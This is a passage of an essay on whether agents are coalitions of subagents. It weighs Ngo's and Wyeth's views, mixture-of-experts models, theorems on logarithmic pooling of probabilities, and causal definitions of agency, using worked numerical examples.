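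Unlike an employee, Joan's love of music can't leave for somewhere better organised, but it may still have some power. Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, thought that people who reject a boss's authority more often malinger or become deliberately unreliable than leave. If Joan gives up her Tuesday cello for overtime, she may be listless at work and forget to order the worming tablets. But the musical part of her has to live with the consequences, so this is a weaker threat than leaving.

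Joan can't easily dismiss her anxious part either, because she has nothing to replace it with. When Leah buys the press, she gains power over Tom because she can find somebody else to run it. If he were indispensable, they would go on bargaining much as before. If Joan has subagents at all, she is like a company whose entire staff is indispensable, and on Hart's theory we should expect the bargaining inside her to continue. This favours Ngo's view, but only if we already grant that she has subagents.

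Joan's parts may not have existed before she did, either. Ngo said Scott Garrabrant had convinced him that he was confusing the idea that a large agent has obligations to existing agents with the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones. Large agents might instead create new subagents as they need them. Ngo mainly meant the idea about obligations, so his theory doesn't require Joan's love of music to have existed before it became part of her.

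Companies create new parts too. If a bank sets up a compliance department, the department soon develops its own views and defends its budget, but it can't leave to join another bank. It is therefore a better comparison for a subagent than an employee is. But if the bank closes the department, the people who worked there can look for other jobs, whereas no separate agent would remain if Joan stopped caring about music.

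## Whether every agent has subagents

The comparison with companies supports Ngo's picture of Joan only if she has subagents. Cole Wyeth, who also works on the theory of agency, doubts that agents in general have them. After hearing Ngo speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, he set out his objections in a comment on Ngo's post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, which criticises the view that ideal reasoning consists in assigning degrees of belief to propositions.

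Wyeth took Ngo to be claiming that an agent is by definition a set of cooperating subagents, that only such agents can cope with hard domains, where they have to invent new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a single agent. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

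### Picking up a cup

If every agent consists of agents, then Joan's love of music consists of agents, each of those consists of agents, and so on without end. Wyeth thinks this can't be literally true. He adds that without a base case, an agent without subagents, the definition may not distinguish agents from other things, since a table is arguably a set of cooperating molecules made of cooperating atoms. Similarly, we can define an ancestor as "a parent, or a parent of an ancestor", but "a parent of an ancestor" alone doesn't tell us who qualifies.

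Ngo thinks the division stops at agents with domains so simple, such as recognising shapes in the visual field, that they don't need new concepts. A subagent that picks up cups looks about one second ahead, so it has little to plan. Ngo is willing to call it a utility maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to picking up the cup within the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. Suppose a quick grab succeeds 90% of the time and knocks the cup over 5% of the time, while a slow reach succeeds 70% of the time and knocks it over 1% of the time. The grab has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the reach 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the subagent reaches slowly.

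This repairs the definition but requires dropping the claim that every agent is a coalition. An agent is now either a maximiser with a very narrow task or a coalition of agents.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* describes another possible solution, which Wyeth finds in the work of the biologist Michael Levin. If there is no strict line between agents and other things, we could score how much agency something has. A system that scored 100 might consist of systems that scored 95, which consist of systems that scored 90, and so on down to things that hardly count as agents. But agency doesn't seem to decrease this steadily in living things. Wyeth cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does, so Joan's kidney would score lower than the cells that make it up.

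### A program that learned Pac-Man

Wyeth also gave examples of agents that seem to have no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmer wrote, and picks the move with the best score after the opponent's strongest reply. We can explain its play by its beliefs about the board and its goal of a high score, and no part of it has a different goal. Ngo could put this engine in his base case because chess is a narrow domain, though the engine plans much further ahead than the subagent that picks up cups.

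His second example, MC-AIXI-CTW, is harder to fit in. Veness, Ng and colleagues built it as a practical version of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). It predicts its next observations by averaging a huge number of simple models called prediction suffix trees, each of which forecasts the next bit of data from the most recent bits. It gives more weight to trees that are small or have forecast well. It then simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures and picks the action with the highest average reward.

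The program came close to the best possible play in noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Veness and colleagues also tried it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, where it could sense only part of its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. So one design with a single reward and a single set of beliefs can learn different games from scratch.

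But Ngo's claim was about agents that have to form new concepts, and he says that agents with separate beliefs and goals, as theorists now describe them, can't do this. MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't refute him, because Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real-world images or sound.

The program's trees might count as subagents, because they behave rather like traders. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who always bet the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The market price is then the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and their wealth shifts by Bayes's rule, as Alice and Bob's influence over their robot does.

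Suppose one trader has a quarter of the money and thinks there is a 90% chance that the next bit will be a 1. The other has the rest and thinks the chance is 50%. The price is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the bit is a 1, the first trader's share of the money rises to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 37.5%. If we replace the traders with two suffix trees, and their money with the trees' weights, we get the same numbers.

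However, the traders in this model don't consider how their own bets affect the price, and a suffix tree doesn't plan. It makes the same forecast whether its weight is rising or falling. If subagents must compete strategically, as Ngo believes, suffix trees aren't subagents.

### The Portuguese man o' war

Wyeth accepts that some living things consist of smaller ones. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that each do a specialised job and can't survive alone. Most people who see one take it for a jellyfish. Wyeth thinks this mistake matters little, because the coalition works so well that we can ignore its members. He expects other agents that join tightly to become components of a machine with one purpose too, and he doesn't expect close cooperation among equals to last.

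In his view, evolution and training favour this because they keep an internal structure only if it helps the whole agent form beliefs and pursue goals. He also thinks Ngo misreads the fact that animals are made of cells. A cell twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it has half as much surface per unit of volume for taking in food and getting rid of waste. Large animals therefore need many cells, however they make decisions. Computers don't face this limit, and their transistors aren't agents.

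Ngo didn't respond to the biological examples because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions were too different to settle the matter in writing. Replying that the man o' war is still a coalition wouldn't have helped anyone predict where it will go, because that depends on the wind and not on how its float and tentacles interact. An agent can therefore consist of organisms and still give us no reason to explain it as a coalition. By contrast, predicting whether Joan will play the cello on Tuesday may well require knowing what her musical part was promised, because her parts, if she has them, want different things.

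### Objecting to a plan one can't follow

Ngo's main argument for subagents is that they let an agent use several sets of concepts at once. Suppose Joan's brother-in-law invites her to invest in alpacas. Her planning part has a spreadsheet of stud fees and wool prices that makes the investment look excellent. Another part can't find a mistake in the spreadsheet, but it remembers that all his previous schemes ended with Joan lending him money. Ngo wants the second part to be able to object without first learning about wool prices. Joan could try to combine both parts' concepts into one set, but Ngo compares this to merging political factions, where the new party usually ignores some of what the old ones cared about.

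Wyeth agrees that an agent may need several incompatible models, but he doesn't think the agent should want them to compete. He strongly suspects that there are good algorithms for combining them without conflict, though he doesn't say what they are. He also strongly suspects that people settle for subagents because emergence is an elegant and mysterious idea.

But a part can object to a plan in different terms without being an agent. A smoke alarm can interrupt a cook without understanding the recipe. It would be more like a subagent if it stayed silent about burnt toast so that the cook would take it more seriously in a real fire. Ngo's argument shows why an agent needs warnings from outside its current plan. To show that it needs subagents, he would also have to explain why the sources of useful warnings must care about their own influence.

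Ngo thinks an agent wouldn't need a part to give it such warnings if it could plan in the real world as precisely as the chess engine Stockfish does in chess. Stockfish plays moves that break every rule of thumb, because it has calculated enough lines to establish that they work in that position. (Even so, Ngo notes, it is vulnerable to engines based on neural networks.) He therefore expects coalitional agents and AIXI to become alike in the limit, but only well past what he would call superintelligence.

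Wyeth asked whether Ngo was only making a claim about the structure of coalitions, and thought they still act approximately like ordinary agents with beliefs and goals, which Wyeth would have found quite plausible. Ngo said no, because we don't yet know what "approximately" means for agents that are still learning new concepts. That is a fair point, but it also counts against Ngo, because if we can't say what an ordinary agent would do while learning new concepts, we can't check whether a coalition would do something different.

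### Wyeth's second thoughts

Wyeth later wrote that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence, but that he still wasn't convinced that coalitional agency was the right direction.

He had become less confident that a realistic agent's hypotheses ever include the truth, which many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", because they stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it. Joan is part of the world she is trying to predict, so she can't hold a complete model of it.

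If none of the hypotheses is true, Bayesian learning is still a good way to combine the advice of imperfect experts, though not the only one. Suppose a hundred forecasters start with equal weight, and each forecast incurs a loss of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the combined forecast's total loss never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds there are. But if the best forecaster is bad, the combination may be bad too. Wyeth now also sees advantages in methods that use partial experts, and he treats Garrabrant's market in mathematical statements as the extreme case.

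This brings Wyeth a little closer to Ngo, since the part of Joan that knows about her brother-in-law is a partial expert. But such an expert is only a source of forecasts, and deciding in advance how to combine several experts is more like Nesov's listening than bargaining. Wyeth also still endorses the Bayesian approach when one can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

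### Picking a leader at random

Wyeth also doubted that a real coalition would be stable. He suggested that its members might bargain as Garrabrant proposes, by multiplying their expected utilities, but that they could also choose a leader at random, after which the agent would be an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier.

That is true if the members have a good compromise available, such as the week at a friend's cottage, worth 8 to each of Joan's two parts, against 5 for a draw. Alice and Bob have no such compromise when they value every slice of cake equally, since no arrangement would be better for both of them than a coin toss. Bargaining also takes effort. If each of Joan's parts would lose 4 by arguing about the cottage, each would end up with 4 and should prefer the draw. Wyeth's prediction is therefore most plausible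 for members who have little to gain from compromise or find it exhausting.

Ngo conceded that coalitions are unstable in one way, since countries often fall into dictatorship. But he thought dictatorships tend to lose out to countries that avoid this, which makes coalitions more stable in the long run. Another commenter pointed out that democracies only became dominant from the eighteenth century, and expected dictatorships to return once AI can do most people's jobs. We can't learn much about minds from either argument. Neighbours may overtake a badly run country, but Joan has no competing versions of herself that could replace her if one of her parts seized control.

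### Experts that close brackets

Wyeth thought machine learning practice supported his view. The best systems for learning from reward aren't made by combining ten such systems. Random forests, which combine many small decision trees, work well on some problems, but the trees seemed to him more like neurons than ideologies. He also wrote that mixture-of-experts models "don't seem to be worth the cost".

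That last remark is out of date. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks called experts, and a small *router* picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this the dominant choice for scaling language models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for some well-known models:

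| Model | Year | Total parameters | Used per token | Experts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V2** | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 6 of 160 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 |
| **Kimi K2** | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 |

Raschka's *Active Parameter Ratio* lists models up to November 2026, including several that use less than 5% of their parameters for each token. Developers choose this design largely because of cost, since it lets them build a very large model without running all of it at every step.

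This doesn't help Ngo much, though, because the experts are agents in name only. If the router gives expert *i* the weight *g*ᵢ and that expert turns the input *x* into *E*ᵢ(*x*), the layer's output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where most of the weights are zero. An expert takes in one list of numbers and returns another. It can't bid for a token, turn one down or object to what another expert does with it.

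Researchers disagree about how well we can describe what the experts do. Herbst and colleagues found that they tend to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, rather than in whole subjects such as biology. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found many of the patterns hard to interpret. They trace specialisation to the way the model arranges its internal representations, because the router sends similar representations to similar experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites evidence that experts contribute to a shared representation rather than working as isolated modules. None of these findings suggests that an expert has goals of its own. The design's success shows that dividing up the work is useful, but Wyeth could accept that without believing in coalitional agency.

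### When a part counts as a subagent

The disagreement about these examples would be easier to settle with an agreed test for subagents. Jan Kulveit borrows one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which asks whether it is useful to predict something's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Both the whole and its parts must pass, but the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, may have some agency, but not much.

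Kulveit's test depends on what people find useful, and they disagree about whether dividing the human mind into agents is useful. One commenter on his proposal thought it was of little use and appealed more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. A commenter on Ngo's 2025 post thought neuroscience supports the idea, and compared subagents to political parties that split and re-form as the situation changes.

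Ngo's own test is stricter, if *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a private conversation with him correctly. A subagent must have *situational awareness*, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. The accountant on the library committee easily passes this test, but a kidney, a suffix tree and an expert that closes brackets do not.

But the subagent that picks up cups also seems to fail the test, because its goals don't extend beyond the next second. By this test, the lowest-level agents in Ngo's theory aren't subagents, so an agent made only of them would have no subagents. He could relax the test for small parts, but then he would need another reason to exclude the experts that close brackets.

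Wyeth requires the parts to be big enough, compared with the whole, for us to see them as negotiators with different objectives whose compromise decides what the agent does. This requirement also excludes the cup subagent, and it fits Ngo's description of subagents as complicated as people.

Subagents may also differ in how closely the larger agent manages them, as someone suggested in reply to Ngo. If you want caffeine and decide on coffee, part of your mind sets about getting it. If the coffee machine is broken and you decide on tea instead, you don't want that part to keep fighting until you walk to a café in the rain. A mind can prevent this by limiting what the part may consider, or by shutting it down. But strict limits tend to rule out useful thoughts as well as harmful ones, so the mind may do better to rely on parts that already value honesty and cooperation. The evidence for this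 is mostly one person's observation, but the distinction is useful for predicting what an agent will do, because we can usually ignore a closely managed part, while a part with more freedom may change the outcome.

Some agents are made of parts that aren't agents themselves and that each supply only a piece of agency. A robot lawnmower may have a grass-height setting, a sensor that finds the edge of the lawn, a program that plans its route, and blades. These give it a goal, an awareness of its situation, an ability to plan, and a way to act. We can explain why it turns at the flower bed by what it believes and is trying to do, but we wouldn't attribute beliefs and goals to the blades or the height setting.

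### What is left of the claim

Ngo's claim fails as a definition. The chess engine and the lawnmower are agents in the ordinary sense without being coalitions, and Ngo accepts in his own base case that an agent need not be a coalition. Whether every agent able to cope with an unfamiliar world must be a coalition is still an open question. MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't refute that claim, but nobody has shown that good objections have to come from agents.

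It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some agents, probably including people, have parts that respond strategically to each other, and that we can understand these agents better by asking what their parts want and how they bargain. The same may be true of agents much more intelligent than we are. This claim doesn't contradict Nesov's view of what "agent" should mean, and he never denied that an individual could contain something like a market.

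Nesov and Ngo could still disagree about design. Nesov's listener can take warnings from a smoke alarm, a tide table or an imagined sceptic about alpacas, and only the sceptic resembles an agent. But if Ngo is right that anything capable of learning will also learn to protect its influence, the listener will have to bargain more with her sources as they become more useful.

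## Whether any agent can be described as composite

In the model that Ngo developed with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, Wyeth's chess engine has as many subagents as we like, even though it seems to have none, provided it has a nonzero chance of playing every legal move. The same is true of Joan and of a fair die. This is because the model represents an agent only by the probabilities of the outcomes it brings about, and a list of probabilities is easy to split into other lists.

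### A monster under three beds

Statisticians call combining several people's probabilities *pooling*. The simplest method, *linear pooling*, averages them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates its main drawback with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed a 0.04% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, but the average gives that bed only about a 50% chance.

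*Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities instead. If the experts have equal weight, we take the square root of the product of their probabilities for each bed, then scale the results to add up to 1. The third bed now gets about 95%, because a very low probability from either expert nearly rules a bed out.

If the members' probabilities for an outcome *o* are P₁(*o*), P₂(*o*) and so on, and their weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, the linear pool is

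P(*o*) = β₁P₁(*o*) + β₂P₂(*o*) + … + βₙPₙ(*o*),

and the logarithmic pool is

ln P(*o*) = β₁ ln P₁(*o*) + β₂ ln P₂(*o*) + … + βₙ ln Pₙ(*o*) − ln *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from *Z*, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum with the logarithms as utilities. But the group doesn't pick the outcome with the highest sum. It brings about each outcome with the probability that the pool gives it.

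### Home, dancing or the opera

Lee and colleagues use pooling for goals as well as beliefs, because in active inference an agent's predictions also show what it wants. When outcome *o* happens, the welfare of member *i* is ln Pᵢ(*o*), which is always negative but closer to zero the more probable the member thought *o* was. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise log probability.

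A member gains from joining if it does better on average when the group's probabilities govern what happens than when its own do:

Σ P(*o*) ln Pᵢ(*o*) > Σ Pᵢ(*o*) ln Pᵢ(*o*).

Suppose Joan has a sociable part and a musical part, and both prefer staying at home on Saturdays to anything else. The sociable part's second choice is dancing, the musical part's is the opera, and each strongly dislikes the other's second choice.

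| | Home | Dancing | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sociable part** | 60% | 39.99% | 0.01% |
| **Musical part** | 60% | 0.01% | 39.99% |
| **Linear pool** | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 97.94% | 1.03% | 1.03% |

On its own, the sociable part expects

0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3999 × ln 0.3999 + 0.0001 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.674.

In the logarithmic pool it expects

0.9794 × ln 0.6 + 0.0103 × ln 0.3999 + 0.0103 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.605,

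so it gains about 0.07, and so does the musical part. Each nearly vetoes the other's second choice, which leaves little except the evening at home that both prefer. In the linear pool each expects −2.33, because it now spends one Saturday in five on something it can hardly bear.

Linear pooling gives the same probabilities as a random ballot, so on this measure the voting rule that Ngo favoured does badly.

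### Who can gain

Averaging fails in general, not just on Joan's Saturdays. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain equals

own entropy − group's entropy − mismatch.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly the member's probabilities fit the group's, and it is never negative. A member therefore gains only if the group's probabilities are less spread out than the member's, by enough to make up for the mismatch. For the sociable part in the logarithmic pool, the sum is 0.674 − 0.115 − 0.490 = 0.069. But an average of different distributions is always more spread out than its members are on average, so at least one member must lose.

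Averaging can't benefit one of Joan's parts without harming another, even if we replace the logarithmic score with the quadratic score, which is matched to averaging, as the measure of their welfare. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found that each way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of pooling them. The logarithmic score's match is the logarithmic pool.

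The logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either if there are only two outcomes, because the probability it gives each outcome lies between the probabilities its two members give. A part gains when the pool makes its favourite outcome more likely than the part would alone. Suppose Joan can only stay in or go out, and two of her parts give staying in 60% and 90%. The pool gives it about 79%, so the first part gains and the second loses. If the parts favour different outcomes, both lose.

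With three outcomes it can. Home rose to 98%, although neither part gave it more than 60%, because both parts had the same first choice but disagreed about everything else. Lee and colleagues proved that such groups exist for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight.

In other groups, no choice of weights lets any part gain. Suppose three parts of Joan have different favourites, and each gives its own favourite 98% and the other two outcomes 1% each. A part then gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 98%. But unless one part has all the weight, the pool gives every favourite less than 98%, so all three parts lose, by amounts that depend on the weights.

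A member may also gain while one of its own parts loses. Suppose Joan's sociable part is split into two halves of equal weight. One gives home 2.4%, dancing 97.5% and the opera 0.02%, while the other gives home 98.9%, dancing 1.1% and the opera almost nothing. Pooling the two halves gives the sociable part's original probabilities, so replacing it with them doesn't change Joan's Saturdays. But the half that loves dancing stays at home almost every week, and its welfare falls from −0.12 to −3.72. Similarly, a trade union can gain from a deal that ruins one of its branches. This is awkward for a theory that should hold at every scale, because a coalition that looks unanimous at one level may be exploiting a member's part one level down.

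### A fair die with two factions

Lee and colleagues proved the result that bears most directly on the dispute. If an agent gives every outcome some probability, however small, we can split it into any number of subagents, all different from each other and from the agent, whose logarithmic pool is exactly that agent.

The method is simple. To split an agent into two subagents of equal weight, we choose almost any probabilities P₂ for one of them and give the other

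P₁(*o*) ∝ P(*o*)² / P₂(*o*).

Multiplying P₁ by P₂ and taking the square root cancels P₂ and gives P. For example, a fair die can be described as a coalition of two factions. One makes a six twice as likely as any other number, and the other makes it half as likely. The two biases cancel, so every number has a one-in-six chance.

In this model, every agent can be split into subagents, and we can even choose some of them beforehand. If we require one of the die's subagents to strongly favour threes, we can always find others that correct for it. This is like factorising numbers when fractions are allowed. The number 7 is not a product of smaller whole numbers, but it can be written as 2 × 3.5 or 4 × 1.75.

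The model has the feature that Jan Kulveit wanted from a theory of agents made of agents, because pooling lists of probabilities gives another list of the same type, which can join a larger pool. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to it never changes the larger group, as long as the member's weight is divided correctly among them. But this works equally well when the probabilities describe a die instead of a family.

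Requiring every member to gain is more selective. A fair die fails this requirement because its probabilities are uniform, and no faction does better by joining such a group. The probabilities for Joan's Saturdays meet it, as would any probabilities close enough to them.

Yet meeting this demand doesn't show that Joan really has a sociable part, because the demand depends only on the probabilities. A spinner that lands on "home" 97.94% of the time and on each of the others 1.03% of the time also passes. The same probabilities can also be split in more than one way that meets the demand. Suppose one part gives home 71.55%, dancing 28.43% and the opera 0.02%, and the other swaps the last two figures. They pool to the same Saturdays, and each gains more than the original parts did, going from −0.599 to −0.429.

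Lee and colleagues wanted to rule out splitting an agent into near-copies of itself. They proved that near-copies can't all gain, except possibly when their differences balance out in a particular way. Joan's Saturdays are an exception. If one part gives home 97.93%, dancing 1.14% and the opera 0.93%, and the other swaps the figures for dancing and the opera, both gain very slightly.

### What each side can take from this

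Nesov could argue that the splitting theorem supports his view. If every agent in the model can be described as composite, and in countless incompatible ways, then calling an agent composite adds no information beyond its probabilities. An individual who adopted the pooled probabilities could behave exactly like the pool of Joan's two parts, just as Ruth could spend the library money exactly as the committee would.

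Ngo could answer that the theorem removes the presumption in favour of the individual, since nothing in the mathematics makes Joan more basic than her parts or her family. He could add that the interesting question is which coalitions hold together, and that the theorems about mutual gain begin to answer it. They explain, for instance, why members who share a first choice but disagree about the rest may do well together, while three fanatics won't.

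I think the theorem supports Nesov more than the other side on the meaning of "agent", because a definition that requires subagents excludes nothing in a model where everything has them. On explanation, it gives both sides reason for caution, since a division into subagents that fits an agent's behavior may be one of infinitely many that fit equally well. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that their subagents needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a neural network.

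Different splits make different predictions once something changes the weights. Suppose Joan makes new friends and her sociable part's weight rises from a half to four-fifths. On the original split, she should go dancing on about 11% of Saturdays. On the split that starts from 71.55%, the figure is 8.5%. So behavioural tests could favour one split over another, but only if we can independently measure how much the weights changed. In their application to language models, Lee and colleagues argue that training which strengthens a helpful persona while keeping overall behaviour nearly the same must also strengthen some opposed persona.

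### Wanting the boiler to break down

The model treats belief and preference as one thing, which is a problem when an agent expects something bad. Suppose Joan's anxious part thinks there is a 60% chance that her boiler will break down this winter. Under the model, its welfare is ln 0.6 if the boiler breaks down and ln 0.4 if it doesn't, so it should prefer a breakdown.

Beliefs and preferences also call for different ways of pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a coin whose bias could be anything. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, and each concludes that the next toss has a two-thirds chance of heads. That is still the right answer if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, there is twice as much evidence and the right answer is three-quarters. Both kinds of pool give two-thirds in either case. By contrast, if two parts of Joan each want a holiday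 to the same degree, she has no reason to want it more than either of them does.

It is also unclear what the members gain by joining. If the sociable part's 60% means that it would like to stay in on three Saturdays out of five, then staying in on 98% of them should disappoint it. If the 60% means only that it likes home best, it could stay in every week on its own. Its welfare would then be ln 0.6, or about −0.511, which is higher than the −0.605 it gets from the coalition. The model shows a gain from joining only because its baseline is a member who, when alone, acts on its second choice 40% of the time.

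The conclusion for two outcomes also changes if gain is defined differently. Suppose Alice and Bob are forecasters who give rain 80% and 20%, and a client pays each according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, plus a fee that keeps the pay positive. If they report honestly, their scores add up to ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 ≈ −1.83 whether or not it rains. If they both report 50%, the total is 2 × ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39, so by colluding they earn more in total in either case and can share the difference. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) notes that experts who disagree can do this under any rule that pays each expert for their own forecast and makes honesty the only best policy for an expert acting alone. Alice and Bob gain because the client scores the forecast they agreed on, whereas Joan's parts keep judging every outcome by their original probabilities.

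Lee and colleagues analyse one choice at a time, so Joan's parts can't agree to go dancing this week and to the opera next week unless we redefine an outcome as a series of Saturdays. The model also leaves out the promises between younger and older selves that were so important in Ngo's 2024 essay.

Nor do the subagents behave strategically, although they could gain by exaggerating. Suppose two equally weighted parts assign probabilities of 60% and 40% to staying in. If both report honestly, the pool is 50%. If the first reports 90% instead, the pool is 71%, which raises its welfare from −0.714 to −0.628 and lowers the other's to −0.799. People can have this incentive even when they want the same thing. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies people who share an interest in how a public fund performs but disagree about the probabilities. They also exaggerate, so their reports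 look polarised whatever they believe.

The median resists exaggeration better, as it did with the flatmates' heating, and Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, conclude that it performs reasonably well overall. But they show that medians taken question by question can be inconsistent, as the majority votes of Clara's three judges were. For example, a panel's median forecasts of output per worker and of the number of workers may not multiply to its median forecast of total output. The inconsistency is starker with Joan's three fanatics, where the median probability of each outcome is 1%, so the three medians add up to 3% instead of 100%.

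Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, found a sharper conflict between fairness and honesty. Automated market makers are programs that trade digital assets at prices set by a formula, and Feys asked whether the people who deposit the assets could choose the formula together. For a common family of formulas, a short list of fairness conditions forces them to use a logarithmic pool of their preferred weights. With three or more assets, such a pool rewards depositors for misreporting their preferences unless one depositor decides everything, which the fairness conditions forbid. With two assets, a rule similar to the median can be fair without rewarding dishonesty.

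The two sets of theorems don't combine directly, because Feys assumes that each depositor wants a result as close as possible to their own list, whereas Joan's parts often prefer something more extreme. But together the theorems suggest a problem for Ngo. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member only when there are at least three outcomes, and Feys finds that in those cases members can't all have both an equal say and a reason to be honest.

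## How to tell whether a group acts as one agent

Since we can in theory split almost anything into subagents, it might be better to start with the parts and ask when they act as a whole. The library committee is composite because a will set it up that way, and Ruth is composite in effect because she chose to listen. On a third view, a group is an agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as one, regardless of how it became composite.

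Philosophers have long defended versions of the view that an agent is whatever we can interpret as one. *Interpreting Organizations*, for example, argues that organisations qualify. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise the idea in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They note that a jazz band can improvise without a leader and that buyers and sellers in a market want different things, so a group may act as one without a chain of command or a common aim. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has.

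### A mouse on the ice

Their work builds on a test for single agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed that an agent is something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it knew this. In their example, a mouse can step left or right on slippery ice, and it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. Stepping right gets the mouse the cheese with probability

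0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and stepping left with probability 0.3. If we start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, it will step left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if we widen the pipe.

A *causal game* is a diagram of such a situation, showing decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows from each to whatever it influences. The version used here also includes the rule behind each item, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse picks a direction, and shows which rules respond to which others. For example, the mouse's rule responds to how slippery the ice is, but not the other way round.

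### Wanting nothing in particular

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. Something is an agent if, whatever the other rules in the game are, its rule is one that a rational pursuer of that utility could adopt. They mostly take "rational" to mean *best response*, so the rule must give the highest expected utility when the other rules stay fixed.

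Under this definition alone, everything counts as an agent. If a utility function gives every outcome a 5, no action can be a mistake, so even the rock in the pipe is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description of the rock makes no false predictions only because it makes no informative ones. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its rule differs in at least two situations, which is true of the mouse but not the rock.

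However, this only partly fixes the problem. A wooden door swells in a damp climate and sticks at a push that would once have opened it. Its rule has changed, and the utility function that gives everything a 5 still fits, so the door counts as a non-trivial agent. We could exclude it by also requiring a utility function that rules out something the door might have done. The older test, from Kenton and colleagues, already excludes it by checking whether a thing stops adapting once its behaviour has no effects. The mouse would stop, but the door would swell even if nobody used it.

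The word "agent" needs some constraint, because if an agent can be any program, as Nesov suggested, we learn nothing from calling something an agent. The useful constraint is on how a thing responds to its circumstances, and it doesn't require the thing's parts to be agents.

The constraint may be too strict. If we changed the rules of chess so that losing your king won the game, Cole Wyeth's basic chess engine would still defend its king, because its programmer wrote the scoring formula for the old rules. Its rule is as fixed as the rock's. Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when people were cold. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. They treat a trained AI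 system that has stopped learning in the same way. This use of the word is defensible, but it excludes something most people in this dispute would call an agent.

### The busker and his sister

To apply the definition to a group, we need a way to replace many variables with a few. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of recording the total number of votes for a law in place of a hundred individual votes. The total is enough to determine the result if any 51 votes pass the law. If the chairwoman has a veto, the same total can lead to different results, so we also need to know how she voted.

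A group counts as an agent if it is an agent in a simple model that is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one. This means that changing something in the detailed model and summarising the result always gives the same outcome as summarising the change first and applying it to the simple model.

The main example is a kind of learning program called an *actor-critic*. One part, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose Leo is a busker and his sister Mia tells him how likely he is to earn £50 at the station or the market. Leo doesn't care about money and just likes to go wherever Mia's figure is higher. Mia doesn't care about it either, and only wants her predictions to be accurate. Her score is

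−(reward − prediction)²,

where the reward is 1 if he earns the £50 and 0 if he doesn't.

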